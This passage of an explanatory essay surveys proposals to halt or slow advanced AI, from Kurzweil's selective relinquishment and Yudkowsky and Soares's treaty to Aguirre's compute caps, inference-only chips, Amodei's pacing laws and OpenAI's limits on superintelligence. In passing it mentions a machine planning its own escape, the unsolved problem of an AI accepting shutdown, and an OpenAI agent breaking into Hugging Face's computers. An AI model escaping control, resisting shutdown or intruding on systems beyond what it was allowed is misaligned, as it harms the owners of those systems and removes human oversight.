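Kurzweil favoured what More called "fine-grained relinquishment", which meant giving up particular dangerous designs and continuing with the rest of the field. In nanotechnology, for example, Kurzweil supported guidelines against building machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Drexler had suggested nanomachines that would quickly stop working without an essential ingredient that is rare in nature.

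A company loses little by following rules like these, so it has little reason to cheat, and the rules can prevent accidents even if inspection is weak. But they won't stop someone who wants to do harm. Max More expected less cautious developers to refuse even this much, and concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster to defend themselves.

Selective relinquishment is harder to apply to AI, because the same ability often makes a machine both useful and dangerous. For example, a machine that can plan a company's expansion can probably also plan its own escape. Self-improvement may be an exception, since people could use a capable model in medicine or accounting while agreeing not to let it design its successor.

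### Why Yudkowsky wanted a halt

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international treaty to stop all work that could produce superintelligence. Soares told The Spectator, in *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, that states should back the treaty with military force. He said they should be prepared, as a last resort, to bomb data centres, even those of a rogue state with nuclear weapons.

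Yudkowsky, who had once hoped to build the first superintelligence himself, now wanted a much stricter ban than any Hibbard had proposed. But his basic argument was still that the first superintelligence must have the right goals from the start. In 2001 he had hoped that a careful team could manage this.

Yudkowsky lost that hope for two main reasons. Companies now train enormous neural networks instead of designing a mind piece by piece, so even their engineers cannot work out a model's goals from its numbers. Research on controlling such machines had also gone slowly. His own institute had failed to solve even the simplified problem of a machine that accepts a shutdown button. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It is natural to conclude that people should not try to build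 such machines if they have to get it right on the first attempt and don't know how.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the premise. He told The Spectator that no one knows how to build such a machine and that people would have time to stop a malevolent one. If a killer robot is chasing you, he said, just shut the door. That is good advice for robots, but it doesn't work for software agents like OpenAI's, which broke into Hugging Face's computers ten months later.

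Scott Aaronson supported much of what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted, including safety tests and international bodies with the power to pause AI. He put the chance of AI killing everyone at 2% or higher, and thought people had to weigh this against how much AI might help with disease, climate change and nuclear war. He also thought a halt was politically impossible at the time.

The case for using force depends heavily on estimates of the danger from AI. Soares guesses that a child born today is more likely to die because of AI than to finish high school. Someone who believes this might accept a serious risk of nuclear war to prevent it, but for someone who puts the danger at 2%, bombing a nuclear power could easily be the greater risk.

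### Limits on computing power today

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a more practical version of Berglas's idea. He wants to prevent machines that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, while allowing "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these. Companies would have to report how much computation they use, and governments would set hard caps on it. Security features in AI chips, similar to those in modern phones, would help enforce the caps. Aguirre considers this feasible because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips.

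He would cap the computation used to train a model, to keep it from becoming too capable, and the computation used to run it, to keep it from operating too fast for people to follow. Wiener and Vinge had worried about that speed. He also wants developers of the most dangerous systems to be strictly liable for any harm. Unlike Joy, he would let humanity build more powerful machines later, if it deliberately chose to and had learned how to do so safely.

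Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a related plan that more than two dozen researchers published in October 2026. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are not practical for training. Manufacturers could also restrict the chips to approved models.

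Ending production of training chips would restrict the public much less than limiting them to Berglas's 10 megahertz computers, because people could go on using the AI they already have. Any dangers from existing models would remain, though Aguirre's cap on running them might reduce those dangers. The plan also faces the problem Berglas admitted, because it would leave existing training chips in data centres. Governments would have to remove or monitor those as well.

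Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A cap low enough to be safe today may be too high in five years, when programmers can do more with the same number of operations. A cap would also restrict large but harmless models, such as those that predict the weather.

### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers limits on what a model can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Employees of AI companies gave their letter a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei rejected a complete halt partly for Vinge's reason, because he thought not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers.

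On 30 November, he added proposals for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would cover only the companies with the most advanced models. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do, making it harder to cheat.

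Regulators could also stop a model that passed a certain level of capability without a matching improvement in safety. Such a threshold tracks the danger more closely than a cap on computing power, but Amodei did not propose any figures. Testers also can't measure a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained, so the rule may take effect only after a dangerous model exists.

Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement is a form of selective relinquishment. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared the limit to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has begun with a wait of only 14 days, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and has postponed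 the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei also thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which leaves little time to spare. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, two waits of 90 days would use up a six-month lead, and six waits of 60 days would use up a year's. The real loss would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the waits. To protect the lead, Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports and limit China's remote access to data centres. But this makes it harder to persuade China that the aim is safety rather than victory.

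OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, wanted to limit how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities and let developers relax the limits as safety methods improved. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine if it was far beyond their understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Such a limit requires measuring how much more intelligent a machine is than people, which gets harder once people can no longer follow its work.

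Critics doubted the plans and the motives. The technology entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who would regulate it. Le Pogam also thought the leading companies would write the rules and shut out competitors. From the opposite side, thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was itself racing towards superintelligence and leading others to race too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion 11 days before Amodei's second essay.

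A conflict of interest doesn't make a proposal wrong, and a law would prevent less careful rivals from profiting when Anthropic slowed down. But so far neither company has slowed down much. A Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), points out that both kept releasing frontier models that autumn.

Some American politicians wanted to go much further, with a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Joy had asked who would enforce relinquishment. Under this bill the federal government would, but only within the United States. World leaders also called for restraint at the United Nations that month. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their call but wanted practical solutions.

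The Associated Press reported in late September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Since he also supported a kill switch, his position was close to building the machines as fast as possible and relying on being able to turn them off, which Joy and Berglas had considered inadequate. Nautilus reported in October that China's government had also refused to slow AI through regulation.

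Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law like the one Amodei wants. Trump could still veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him.
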